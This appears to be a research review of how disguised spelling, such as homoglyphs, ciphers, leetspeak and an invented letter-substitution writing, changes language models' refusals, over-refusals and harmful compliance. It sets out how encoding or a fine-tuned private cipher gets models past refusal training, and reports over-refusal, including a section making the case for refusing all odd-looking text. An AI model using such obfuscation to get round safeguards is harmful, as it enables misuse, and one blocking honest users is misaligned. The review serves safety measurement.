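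GPT-4o was the exception when requests were encoded. Its fulfilment rate rose by 12 and 16 points with two of the encodings and fell by 20 and 30 points with the others. Xie and colleagues suggest that it was better at understanding complex instructions. Models of that time varied widely in their ability to decode text. In *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) asked five of them to decode harmless texts and scored the results from 0 to 1. On the easiest cipher, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.99, GPT-4o 0.96 and Mistral Large 0.07.

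Reading ability doesn't explain every drop in fulfilment. GPT-4o scored 0.94 on Morse code in that test, yet its fulfilment in SORRY-Bench fell by 20 points when the instructions were written in it. This may be because SORRY-Bench asks models to reply in the same encoding. A model could understand an instruction and be willing to help, but still fail to write a usable answer in Morse code.

Scoring can also hide harmful answers, as Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*. They repeated the twenty rewritings on newer models, using software that, like the original benchmark's, decodes every answer before the judge sees it. If a model answers an encoded request in ordinary English, the decoding garbles the answer and the judge scores the request as unfulfilled, however harmful the answer was.

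In tests by Latif and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 fulfilled 0.8% of the encoded instructions on average, and the much smaller Qwen3 8B, with reasoning switched on, fulfilled 0.9%. In plain text, the figures were 23.2% and 58.6%. Latif and colleagues warn that a low score on encoded instructions does not establish refusal, and the two models' nearly identical scores may have different causes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could already read Morse code and both ciphers almost perfectly in 2024, so Opus 4.8 very likely understood many of the instructions and either declined them or answered in the wrong format. Qwen may have failed to read them.

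### When models learn to read the request

The protection from misreading is already disappearing for some encodings. The five small models misread Base64 about two thirds of the time, but in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (2026), a work on messages hidden in text, models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families each recovered 86 or 87 of 87 Base64 messages. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that more capable Claude models can decode text that weaker ones can't, and they advise developers not to rely on disguises making a model less capable.

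A model can read leetspeak well without becoming noticeably more harmful. Maddula also tested GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, but reported it separately because some of its answers came back empty after a change of settings, though none of the leetspeak answers did. It read leetspeak much better than Mistral, misreading only 4% of the 300 requests, and gave safe responses to 94%. It gave harmful help with five requests, compared with three in plain text. Some of its safe responses may also have been refusals of odd-looking text.

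Research on translated requests shows more clearly what happens as understanding improves, because it measured understanding separately. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave ten models harmful requests in seven languages. Each request included a link to a web page that would help with it, and the figures below cover only cases in which the model opened the page. In four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, harmful answers fell from 64.3% in English to 52.7% across Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. Refusals stayed at around 25% of answers, while unusable answers rose from 8.2% to 22.0%.

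Nawal and colleagues also asked the models to summarise each request, without the web page, to check whether they understood it. Excluding requests for copyrighted text, the rate of harmful answers fell from 63.8% in English to 53.7% in translation when a model failed to understand the translated request, but stayed about level, at 67.9% and 71.0%, when it did understand. The small models' apparent gain in safety therefore came from requests they could not follow.

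Four closed models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, understood these languages better, and their harmful answers rose from 46.5% to 60.7%. This shows that a disguise that makes a weak model look safer can make a stronger one less safe. It doesn't prove that better reading caused the rise, because these models also differ from the small ones in training, and translation is not the same as altered spelling.

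How much a model's safety score would fall if it read altered spelling better depends on how it treats requests it already understands. Mistral 7B's score would fall the most. With the same refusal habits and perfect reading of leetspeak, it would probably help with more than half of the requests instead of 8%. Developers therefore can't assume that a low rate of harmful answers to requests in altered spelling will carry over to the next version of a model. *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025) recommends checking comprehension before any safety scoring for models that process sound and video. Developers have to repeat this check whenever the model changes.

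## When the model refuses anything that looks odd

Models sometimes refuse disguised text that they can read. Zhang and colleagues tested four open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Tülu 3 8B, which the Allen Institute for AI built from Llama 3.1. When asked to rewrite harmful homoglyph requests in ordinary letters, the models restored between 88% and 98% of them. Yet Llama 3.1 8B refused almost every homoglyph request, harmful or not.

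The requests came from JailbreakBench, a public test set with 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on the same themes. A harmful request involving defamation, for instance, has a harmless partner on the same topic. A model that recognises harm will refuse only the harmful request, rather than refusing both to avoid the topic.

### The harm gap in four models

The harm gap is the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the refusal rate on matched harmless ones. It is 1 if a model refuses every harmful request and no harmless one, and 0 if it refuses both kinds equally often. The table compares refusals per 100 requests for Llama and the other three models.

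| Model | Plain, harmful | Plain, harmless | Plain, gap | Homoglyphs, harmful | Homoglyphs, harmless | Homoglyphs, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92 | 10 | 0.82 | 99 | 99 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92 | 11 | 0.81 | 91 | 30 | 0.61 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95 | 16 | 0.79 | 93 | 48 | 0.45 |
| Mistral 7B | 38 | 1 | 0.37 | 91 | 63 | 0.28 |

The harmless homoglyph requests show that Qwen was still responding to what people asked for, while Llama was not. A tester who sent only the harmful ones would see 99 refusals from Llama and 91 from Qwen, and would probably call Llama slightly safer. With the disguise, Mistral refused more requests of both kinds. Its refusals rose from 38 to 91 for harmful requests and from 1 to 63 for harmless ones, and the change in its harm gap is within the margin of error. Testing only harmful requests would be even more misleading here, because the results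 would suggest that the disguise had made Mistral safer.

The gap between the highest and lowest refusal rates among the four models on harmful requests was 57 points in plain text and only 8 in homoglyphs. Zhang and colleagues simulated four identical models to see how large a gap chance would produce. The simulated gap was typically 4 points and was unlikely to reach 8, so the models probably differ, but by too little to rank them. For harmless requests, the gap grew from 15 points in plain text to 69 in homoglyphs.

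Neither the length of the requests nor the models' ability to read them explains the gaps. Adjusting for length changed the gaps by at most 0.024, although the harmful requests were longer on average (86 characters against 74). The models also read the harmless homoglyph requests about as well as the harmful ones, except for Tülu, which restored 78% of the harmless requests and 88% of the harmful ones.

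Few researchers have run this comparison. Zhang and colleagues read eleven earlier papers on transformed requests and found only one that reported how often models wrongly rejected harmless requests in the same form. The highest rate it reported was 40%. In 2023, Wei and colleagues included a single harmless question and noticed that one model sometimes refused it. The two widely used tests of over-refusal contain only ordinary text.

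### Suspicion of the framing

Each homoglyph request followed a sentence announcing that the text was encoded. That sentence alone might prompt a refusal, so Zhang and colleagues added a third condition, which kept the announcement but left the request in ordinary spelling. They ran all three conditions together, which gave slightly different figures from the first table. These are the harm gaps:

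| Model | Plain text | Announcement, ordinary spelling | Announcement, homoglyphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.83 | 0.16 | −0.01 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.27 |

Llama reacted mostly to the announcement, a sentence about encoding, which narrowed its gap by 0.67. The characters narrowed it by only another 0.17. With the announcement in front, Llama refused 83 of 100 harmless requests in normal spelling. Qwen reacted to the odd-looking text. The announcement hardly narrowed its gap, but the characters narrowed it by 0.25. Tülu resembled Llama, as the announcement narrowed its gap by 0.28 and the characters by a further 0.09, which could be chance. The announcement seemed to widen Mistral's gap, though that could also be chance, and the characters then narrowed it by 0.21.

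The announcement was false in the third condition, since nothing was encoded, and the contradiction may have prompted some refusals. Also, no condition used homoglyphs without an announcement, as happens when someone pastes in text containing stray Cyrillic letters. Llama might well answer such a person. Maddula did test that combination, but only on harmful requests.

Surrounding instructions caused needless refusals in a larger experiment too. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026), in *IndicJR*, gave twelve models harmless tasks in twelve South Asian languages. When told to declare in a fixed format whether they would comply, refuse or abstain, the models typically refused 50% to 70% of the tasks. Without that instruction, they refused almost none.

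### A second alphabet

Zhang and colleagues tried seven encodings and, for each model, discarded those it couldn't read or mostly copied back. Only homoglyphs and one other encoding passed for more than one model. The other encoding uses the bold letters that Unicode, the standard catalogue of computer characters, provides for mathematics, as in "𝐓𝐡𝐞 𝐦𝐮𝐬𝐞𝐮𝐦 𝐨𝐩𝐞𝐧𝐬 𝐚𝐭 𝐧𝐢𝐧𝐞."

Llama refused 59 harmful and 41 harmless requests in bold letters, a gap of 0.18. Its blanket refusal therefore did not carry over to this encoding, and the loss of its harm gap must depend on the encoding as well as the model. One possible reason is that the announcement names the encoding, and homoglyphs are known as a tool for fraud while bold letters are not. Qwen's gap in bold letters was 0.77, close to its plain-text figure. Mistral could not read the letters at all and refused everything, so its gap of zero shows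 only that it did not understand the requests.

Tülu's results show why a tester should report both refusal rates along with the gap between them. The gap was similar in homoglyphs (0.42) and bold letters (0.38), but Tülu refused far more of both kinds of request in homoglyphs. There it refused 93 harmful requests and 51 harmless ones, about half of the harmless set. In bold letters it refused only 6 harmless requests, but it also refused only 44 harmful ones, less than half of that set.

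### Measurement faults that make models look safer

Zhang and colleagues list twelve faults they found in their own work, one of which led them to withdraw a result about the models' internals. Six of the twelve made models look safer than they were.

Some answers are echoes, which only repeat the encoded request. The researchers had instructed their automated judge, GPT-5 mini, to count echoes and irrelevant replies as refusals. To test the effect, they gave it 1,500 pieces of encoded text with no answer attached, and it labelled every one a refusal. This scoring can greatly change a result. Tülu echoed about three quarters of the requests written in full-width letters, a wide form of the alphabet used with East Asian scripts. Its harm gap was 0.42 when echoes counted as refusals and 0.16 when they were excluded.

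The homoglyph results are more stable. Llama repeated the text of 11 harmful requests and 26 harmless ones, and leaving these out moved its gap by only 0.002. However, two other models relabelled a sample of answers, and from their labels Zhang and colleagues estimated that 63% or 49% of the judge's refusals were really echoes or irrelevant replies. If the share is similar for homoglyphs, many of Llama's 99 refusals of harmless requests contained no statement of refusal. An echo is no more useful than a refusal to the person asking, but Maddula would count an irrelevant reply as a comprehension failure.

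Other faults had the same effect by different routes:

- For the first weeks the researchers measured refusals only in encoded text. A refusal rate of 99% on harmless requests is alarming if the plain-text rate is 10% and unremarkable if it is 95%.
- Their test of comprehension demanded an exact match, so one wrong word made a good restoration count as a failure. Under a corrected rule, 328 answers from two models moved from "could not decode" to "decoded".
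- Their software recorded a missing measurement as a "no", which made it look as though the model had failed to decode the text.

Zhang and colleagues think it is no coincidence that these faults skewed the results in the same direction. A broken test usually shows that no attack succeeded, and nobody looks for a bug because this is the result everyone hopes for. One fault had the opposite effect. A second judge, meant to detect successful attacks, flagged 61% to 70% of answers to harmless plain-text requests. The researchers therefore published no figures for harmful help, and an answer they did not count as a refusal may still have been harmless.

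### The case for refusing disguised text wholesale

Zhang and colleagues take no position on whether a model should refuse all homoglyph text, but there is a reasonable case that it should. Hardly anyone writes an English request in Cyrillic look-alikes by accident, so the disguise is evidence of bad intent. An honest user can usually retype the request in a minute, while nobody can take back harmful help. Some safety software already works on this assumption. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) describes a guard model, a small separate model that screens requests before the chatbot answers. The guard model's written policy lists hiding a request in leetspeak or Base64 as a kind of attack.

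The case for refusing all such text depends on who sends it. Suppose 900 of 1,000 homoglyph requests are harmful. A model that refuses everything turns away 100 honest users. A model with Qwen's refusal rates (91% for harmful requests and 30% for harmless ones) turns away 30 but lets through 81 harmful requests, so blanket refusal looks like the better choice. If only 10 of the 1,000 are harmful, blanket refusal stops about one more harmful request than Qwen does, but turns away 990 honest users instead of 297.

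When someone deliberately encodes a message and says so, the first case may be closer to the truth. But a rule against all odd-looking text would affect many more people. Maddula points out that copying text between websites can introduce homoglyphs and invisible characters, and that programmers routinely paste Base64 into chatbots. Hundreds of millions of people also write Indian languages in Latin letters, which is called romanisation. A Hindi speaker, for example, types "aap kaise hain" for "how are you?" According to *The Invisible Gap* (2026), romanised text made up 83% of Hindi and 73% of Telugu messages in a collection of patients' WhatsApp conversations.

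These writers aren't hiding anything, and spending a minute retyping may be an obstacle for them. *Script Gap* (2025) studied messages to a maternal health service with 41 million patients, where 56% of the messages were romanised. Models judged the urgency of romanised messages less reliably, with an average performance loss of 8.6%, even though their written reasoning often included the right symptoms. A model that refused such messages outright would do even worse.

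### Who gets refused by mistake

The best evidence on harmless text comes from guard models and filters rather than chatbots. Oblakov and colleagues altered 450 harmless and 345 harmful Russian requests in eight ways and counted how many of each their guard model flagged. The last column shows the harm gap calculated from these flags.

| Form of the request | Harmless, flagged (%) | Harmful, missed (%) | Harm gap |
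|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 5.3 | 4.1 | 0.91 |
| All lower case | 3.3 | 4.6 | 0.92 |
| All capitals | 17.3 | 7.0 | 0.76 |
| Random capitals | 19.3 | 13.6 | 0.67 |
| Latin letters | 13.1 | 8.1 | 0.79 |
| Wrong keyboard layout | 26.2 | 12.5 | 0.61 |
| Random symbols inserted | 8.4 | 9.9 | 0.82 |
| Some characters replaced | 12.7 | 12.2 | 0.75 |
| Informal rewriting | 10.7 | 30.7 | 0.59 |

The wrong-layout row covers text typed with the keyboard set to the wrong language, which is a common mistake. For example, a Russian speaker who forgets to switch from English types "ghbdtn" for "привет" ("hello"). The guard flagged about a quarter of harmless requests in this form, five times the normal rate, and writing in capitals alone tripled the normal rate. It also missed more harmful requests in these forms, so flagging more requests did not improve protection. Further training reduced one kind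 of error only by increasing the other. The researchers built this test themselves and used it during development, so the guard may do worse elsewhere.

Dialect can cause bigger jumps in how often harmless text is flagged. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) had a language model rewrite harmless image descriptions in five English dialects, often with spellings such as "sittin'" for "sitting". One open-source filter flagged 15.6% of the descriptions in standard American English, 32.4% in African American Vernacular English and 43.8% in Chicano English. But the rate barely changed in Indian English and fell to about 8% in Jamaican English.

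Kim and colleagues concluded that the filter was reacting to features of the dialects, and apparently not to strangeness in general. They also added random typos to the standard descriptions until these differed from the originals as much as the dialect versions did, by a numerical measure of similarity. The typos did not have the same effect. OpenAI's moderation service erred in the opposite direction and caught fewer harmful descriptions in African American and Jamaican English.

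Chatbots themselves show less sign of penalising dialect. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B, which refused nearly everything in announced homoglyphs, refused 42% of prompts in African American English and 39% in standard English. The refusals typically cited rules against profiling or judging people, so they were mostly about the task rather than the dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) even found fewer refusals when users wrote in African American English or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore, and suggests that dialect makes models worse at noticing sensitive topics. Romanisation had a similar effect in *BanglaShield* (2026), where six language models asked to classify prompts labelled 47.0% of the unsafe ones safe in Bangla script and 63.4% in Latin letters.

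Some results point towards over-refusal. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a version of Mistral 7B refused 61.6% of harmless Punjabi prompts, close to Mistral's 63 refusals of harmless homoglyph requests. Punjabi in its own script is not altered spelling, but it may be similarly unfamiliar to the model. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri found that romanisation reduced compliance with harmless tasks from 75.5% to 41.6% when the prompts also contained attack-like instructions. Their benchmark counts compliance with such prompts as a successful attack, so the drop appears as a gain in safety even though the tasks were harmless. Some of the drop may reflect misreading rather than refusal, because the scoring counts badly formatted replies as abstentions.

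There is little evidence beyond anecdote on everyday typing errors. *E-Bench* (2024) gives an example in which someone asked Llama 2 7B for "search queeirs on 600gle about coidng stuff". The model warned the user against offensive language and then suggested searches about mental health. None of these works tested the spelling of people with dyslexia, whose errors may differ from random typos and keyboard slips.

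### Letter transposition and leetspeak

Zhang and colleagues tested neither letter transposition nor leetspeak. Maddula tested leetspeak but included no harmless requests, and Oblakov and colleagues trained their guard on leetspeak but did not evaluate it on leetspeak. No published study seems to have measured the harm gap for either alteration.

Earlier results give some indirect evidence that models don't generally refuse requests because of odd spelling. GPT-4 solved nearly as many mathematical problems with every word scrambled as it did in normal spelling, so it can't have refused many of them for looking odd. In SORRY-Bench, most models complied slightly more often with misspelled harmful requests than with correctly spelled ones. But mathematical problems are far from any forbidden topic. Harmless requests on sensitive themes are more difficult, because a model that recovers only some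 of the words might recognise the theme and miss the innocent purpose.

The existing measurements also come from small models, as the four that Zhang and colleagues tested have 7 or 8 billion parameters. With 100 requests per condition, differences below about 0.15 are uncertain. Repeating their experiment with transposed letters and leetspeak, with and without an announcement, would be quick for models of that size, since their full set of conditions took between 20 and 75 minutes per model on a single graphics processor.

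## When the model understands the request and complies

Misreading and blanket refusal both keep harmful answers rare, even in a model that would help if it understood the request. Mismatched generalisation predicts that harmful answers become common once a model can read a form of writing that its refusal training never covered. To test this, researchers need a form of writing that the model can be shown to read and that is unlikely to have appeared in its safety training. Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, met both conditions by inventing a form of writing and teaching it to the models.

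### Teaching models a new form of writing

The main rule replaces each letter with another one throughout, as in a newspaper cryptogram. It loses no information, is easy to apply and produces text that looks like neither ordinary misspelling nor a well-known cipher. At first the models could not understand text written this way. GPT-4.1 mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, answered between 79% and 91% of test questions correctly in plain text and none in the new writing. It also gave no harmful answers in the new writing, so it would have had a perfect score on a safety test at that stage.

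The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini and four open models on requests and answers that used the new writing. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet only examples in the prompt, which leaves the models themselves unchanged. In the main experiments, a tenth of the fine-tuning and prompt examples were harmful requests with compliant answers.

Each adapted model answered 100 questions from each of three test sets and 100 harmful requests, in plain text and in the new writing. A program converted the answers back into English, and two language models rated each one's harmfulness from 1 to 5. An answer counted as harmful only if both ratings were at least 3.

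The table shows the results for the fine-tuned models, averaged over three runs. Each cell gives the percentage in plain text, then the percentage in the new writing.

| Model | General knowledge | School science | School mathematics | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 62.7 → 53.0 | 89.0 → 90.0 | 83.0 → 88.0 | 13.3 → 74.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.0 → 37.0 | 57.3 → 72.3 | 63.3 → 64.3 | 3.7 → 67.7 |
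| Gemma 7B | 36.7 → 28.0 | 78.7 → 65.0 | 54.7 → 55.3 | 18.7 → 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54.7 → 40.0 | 75.0 → 68.3 | 75.0 → 4.7 | 3.7 → 67.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 32.3 → 29.0 | 75.0 → 68.7 | 52.7 → 54.0 | 80.3 → 78.0 |

GPT-4.1 mini kept most of its task scores in the altered spelling, but its rate of harmful answers rose from 13.3% to 74.3%. Llama, Gemma and Qwen showed similar rises, although Qwen lost almost all its ability to solve math problems. Mistral complied with most harmful requests even in plain text, so its rate had little room to rise.

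These comparisons cover two forms of writing in the same adapted model, but adaptation had already changed the models. Before adaptation, GPT-4.1 mini scored 79.3% on general knowledge in plain text and gave no harmful answers. After adaptation, it scored 26 points lower in the new writing, a larger drop than the table shows.

The models that only received examples in the prompt showed the same pattern to a lesser degree. Gemini's rate of harmful answers rose from 2.3% to 43.0%, while its task scores changed by 0 to 7.3 points. Claude's rate rose from 0% to 12%. Claude also lost many points on general knowledge. Li and colleagues attribute this loss partly to cautious replies that asked for clarification or withheld an answer.

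### Harmless requests on the same topics

An exam question has one correct answer, while a harmful request usually calls for longer text, so one may be harder to handle than the other in a new form of writing. To check this, the researchers wrote a harmless counterpart for each harmful request, matching its topic, structure and approximate length. One counterpart asks for an article about protecting endangered species.

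GPT-4.1 mini carried out 99.0% of the harmless requests in plain text and 98.3% in the new writing. Llama's rate fell from 91.7% to 87.3%, and the rates for Gemma and Qwen fell by no more than that. In plain text, the four models were between 71 and 88 percentage points more likely to carry out a harmless request than a harmful one. In the new writing, this difference shrank to between 15 and 24 points. These models answered most requests of both kinds in the new writing, whereas Llama 3.1 8B refused both kinds in announced homoglyphs.

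It is less certain how useful the harmful answers were. A person checked 100 of GPT-4.1 mini's answers in the new writing and counted 73 as harmful, close to the automatic count of 75. The main Llama results had no such check, and some of Llama's answers were poor. In one that the paper presents as an example of compliance, Llama offers a script for fraud but then rambles about "a platform" and gives no usable help. Llama's 67.7% may therefore be a better measure of how often it tried to help than how often it succeeded.

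The effect also appeared with other substitution rules and in larger models. With two other schemes, Llama's rate of harmful answers rose by 69 and 56 percentage points. In the much larger Llama 3 70B, the rate rose from 2% to 63%, while task scores changed by no more than three points. On a broader set of harmful requests, GPT-4.1 mini's rate rose from 20% to 67%. The rise was much smaller in three-turn conversations, from 13.3% to 18.7% for Llama 3 8B. Longer conversations may make a request in unfamiliar writing harder to follow, or give the model more chances to detect the harm.

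### Adaptation without harmful examples

Some increase in harmful answers is unsurprising when the adaptation material contains harmful examples, so Li and colleagues varied the share of such examples for Llama 3 8B. The last two columns come from one run in which they sorted the answers to harmful requests in the new writing into compliant, refused and unclear.

| Harmful share of adaptation data | Harmful answers, plain text (%) | Harmful answers, new writing (%) | Refused, new writing (%) | Unclear, new writing (%) |
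|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.7 | 40.3 | 10 | 49 |
| 5% | 2.0 | 61.3 | 12 | 30 |
| 10% | 3.7 | 67.7 | 3 | 26 |
| 15% | 4.3 | 74.0 | 0 | 23 |
| 20% | 5.3 | 79.7 | 0 | 23 |

In the first row, which is the most informative, Llama had seen only harmless requests in the new writing, yet it gave harmful answers to 40.3% of the harmful ones, compared with 1.7% in plain text. Its task scores were about the same in the new writing and in plain text. Clear refusals made up only a small part of the remaining answers, because about half of all answers were neither clear help nor a clear refusal. Training that made those unclear answers clearer without teaching refusal could push the rate of harmful answers well above 40%.

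When the prompt contained only harmless examples, Gemini's harmful answers still rose from 1% in plain text to 11% in the new writing, and Claude's rose from 0% to 28%. Removing the harmful examples thus eliminated most of Gemini's harmful answers but more than doubled Claude's, from 12% to 28%. Claude's increase is unlikely to be chance, even with only 100 requests. Perhaps Claude refused more often when the harmful examples were present because they showed what the exchange was about.

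### Noise in the new writing

If a model must understand a request before it can help, making the text harder to read should reduce both its task scores and its harmful answers. Li and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 8B by randomly deleting, replacing or inserting characters in the new writing. The table gives the percentage of math problems the model solved, and then the percentage of harmful requests to which it gave a harmful answer.

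| Noise level | Deletion | Replacement | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64.3 / 67.7 | 64.3 / 67.7 | 64.3 / 67.7 |
| 10% | 52.3 / 54.3 | 50.0 / 53.3 | 55.0 / 66.7 |
| 20% | 18.7 / 18.0 | 18.3 / 29.7 | 10.0 / 60.7 |
| 30% | 2.0 / 5.7 | 10.7 / 6.7 | 0.3 / 45.0 |
| 40% | 1.3 / 0.7 | 2.7 / 0.7 | 0.0 / 36.0 |

Both figures fell to almost zero with deletions and replacements, as the hypothesis predicts. Harmful answers in plain text stayed below 5% throughout, so the noise did not change how the model treated ordinary requests.

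Insertions did not follow this pattern. At a noise level of 30%, Llama solved almost no mathematical problems but still gave harmful answers to 45% of harmful requests. A person read its answers to 100 of these requests and to their 100 harmless counterparts. For the harmful requests, 37 answers followed the instruction coherently and another 7 were partly related to it. For the harmless ones, 28 followed the instruction coherently and 12 were partly related to it. The remaining answers in both groups were irrelevant or gibberish.

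Llama could therefore still get the gist of many requests, harmful or not, even when it could no longer solve problems that depend on every detail. Inserting characters keeps all the original ones in order, while deletion and replacement remove some of them. The audit also suggests that the automatic judges scored answers slightly too leniently, since their 45% is higher than the 37% of answers that coherently did what the request asked.

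A model can score zero on exam questions in disguised spelling and still understand enough of an open-ended request to start helping. For instance, Llama 3.1 70B's low mathematics score on text full of invisible characters doesn't show that the model would fail to understand a harmful request in the same form. A safer check of comprehension would also include harmless open-ended requests.

### Sycophancy and bias

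Li and colleagues also tested two other kinds of restraint that models learn in post-training, avoiding sycophancy and avoiding social bias. They tested Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini, again with a tenth of the adaptation examples harmful. Sycophancy here means agreeing with the user's stated opinion when the benchmark's reference answer is different. The bias test asks questions that the text gives no basis for answering, such as whether a janitor or a professor did better in high school. The right answer is "undetermined", and bias is measured by how often a model instead picks the person who fits the stereotype.

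| Model | Sycophantic answers, plain → new (%) | Stereotyped answers, plain → new (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.0 → 68.7 | 2.0 → 15.7 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 56.0 → 70.3 | 7.3 → 28.7 |

Misreading could contribute to these rises, since a model that misses part of the question may guess. But it probably doesn't explain all of the bias result. If GPT-4.1 mini guessed evenly between the two people whenever it misread a question, only half of its guesses would match the stereotype. A rise of 21 points would then require it to misread more than 40% of the questions, but its largest loss on the three task sets was under 10 points.

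The sycophancy result is weaker evidence of lost restraint, because both models already sided with the user more than half the time in plain text. Still, the two tests make it less likely that only refusals are affected. The new writing seems to weaken several behaviors learned in post-training while leaving most of the model's knowledge available.

### Does adaptation itself teach compliance?

The main objection to these experiments is that the adaptation may have taught the models to answer any request in the new writing, as well as to read it. Even in the harmless-only condition, the models saw many requests in that writing, and every one received an answer. If the models did learn to answer anything in the new writing, the results would show the effect of the adaptation and little about how far their original refusal training extends.

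The plain-text results largely rule out a simple version of this objection for Llama, that fine-tuning damages refusal in general, because its rate of harmful answers in plain text rose only from 0% to 1.7% after harmless adaptation. Adapting GPT-4.1 mini with some harmful examples raised its plain-text rate from 0% to 13.3%, which is still far below 74.3% but shows that refusal weakened somewhat in familiar writing too.

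Stable refusals in plain text don't rule out the stronger version, in which the model learns to comply only in the new form of writing, because such a model would refuse in plain text exactly as before.

Li and colleagues also added refusals to Llama's adaptation data. With the refusals in plain text, the rate of harmful answers in the new writing fell only from 40.3% to 38.3%. With the same refusals in the new writing, it fell to 8.3%, with no loss in task scores. They conclude that refusal does not automatically carry over to a newly learned form of writing. But the result also fits the objection, because only refusals in the new writing contradict the lesson that every request in that writing gets an answer.

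The prompt-only experiments are better evidence because Gemini and Claude had no additional training that could have overwritten their refusals, and harmful answers rose even when all the examples were harmless. However, language models tend to continue patterns in a prompt, and these prompts consisted of requests followed by answers. The examples may therefore have encouraged compliance as well as taught the models the disguised spelling.

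Another experiment provides stronger evidence against the objection. The fine-tuned models normally restated harmless questions in English before answering them, but answered harmful requests directly in the new writing. This difference could have distorted the comparison, so Li and colleagues removed it in two ways, using only harmless adaptation data.

| Harmful answers in the new writing (%) | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
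|---|---|---|
| Original procedure | 40.3 | 49.3 |
| No restatement of any request | 41.3 | 48.7 |
| Every request restated in English first | 14.3 | 20.7 |

Dropping the restatement for all requests made almost no difference, so the uneven procedure did not cause the effect. Restating every request in English brought most of the refusals back, and Gemma's rate was then close to its plain-text rate of 17.7%. The adaptation data in this condition also contained an answer to every request, so a general habit of answering can't explain why the models complied so much more when they had not written the request out in English. This fits the idea that the models still had their refusal training but the new writing triggered it less reliably. Li and colleagues' tests of Llama's internal activations also support this idea.

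None of this shows how much of the 40.3% comes from the answered examples. To find out, researchers could teach a model the new writing only through exercises in converting text between the two forms, with no requests or answers. If harmful answers still rose sharply, the objection would be much weaker.

### Leetspeak and transposed letters

Li and colleagues did not test leetspeak or letter transposition, and they say their conclusions apply mainly to controlled rewriting of the kind they studied. Everyday altered spelling probably has a smaller effect.

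Many models can already read leetspeak and scrambled words, so they don't need any adaptation that might encourage compliance. These alterations also leave much of the text intact. "The muesum oepns at nnie" still contains "The" and "at", and a longer request would probably keep several complete words that might trigger a refusal. Safety training may include some leetspeak, but it can't include a form of writing that researchers invented later. A model also usually replies to misspelled English in normal English. If it restates the request or begins to describe the harmful content, that text is then in the form in which the model learned to refuse.

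The limited evidence on models without adaptation is consistent with this. GPT-OSS 20B decoded leetspeak well and gave harmful help about as rarely as it did in plain text. In SORRY-Bench, ordinary misspellings raised fulfilment only slightly on average. Both effects are far smaller than the increases of 50 to 60 points in Li and colleagues' fine-tuned models.

Of the text changes tested, reversed text is the closest to letter transposition because it keeps every letter and changes only the order. Gemini's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.0% to 23.3% with reversed text, while its task scores fell by no more than 7 points. Swapping two letters in a word is a much milder change. The reversed-text prompts also included harmful examples, and removing such examples from the substitution-rule prompts lowered the rate of harmful answers from 43% to 11%. It is unknown how often Gemini would comply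 with reversed requests after seeing only harmless examples or none.

The findings apply more directly to someone who deliberately teaches a model a private form of writing. A developer who offers fine-tuning can't rely on plain-text tests to detect the result, because Llama still refused nearly all harmful plain-text requests after adaptation. GPT-4.1 mini went through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which has safety checks, and still showed one of the largest increases.

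### Current frontier models

The commercial models in the main comparison are several releases old. Li and colleagues also tried some newer ones in April 2026, with the same kind of examples in the prompt. GPT-5.3 Instant complied with 1 of 100 harmful requests in the new writing. It refused 96, answering 26 of them in the new writing and 70 in plain English, and the other three answers were unclear. The switch to English could mean that the model recognised the harm, or that it declined to take part in an exchange in strange writing. The comparison of task scores can't show which explanation is right because it covers only Gemini and Claude.

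Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 returned empty messages marked as refusals, which count as refusal of the format under the definitions of the four outcomes. Li and colleagues attribute the empty messages to new filtering by Anthropic. They left both models out of the results because neither answered any prompts written this way. Such a filter prevents harmful answers, but it also hides whether the model would recognise a harmful request.

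Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports results for harmful and harmless requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, but has no separate category for altered spelling in these results. Without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the model gave harmless responses to 94.67% of the harmful requests and refused none of the harmless ones. With the instructions used on Anthropic's chat site, it gave harmless responses to 99.53% of the harmful requests and refused 0.34% of the harmless ones.

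OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests with prompts that other models wrote to get past refusals. Half of the prompts in each fixed set came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, which tests whether resistance extends to unfamiliar attacks. OpenAI reports elsewhere that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity tests of this kind, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI doesn't break down either set of results by spelling, so the improvement could be larger or smaller for disguised text.

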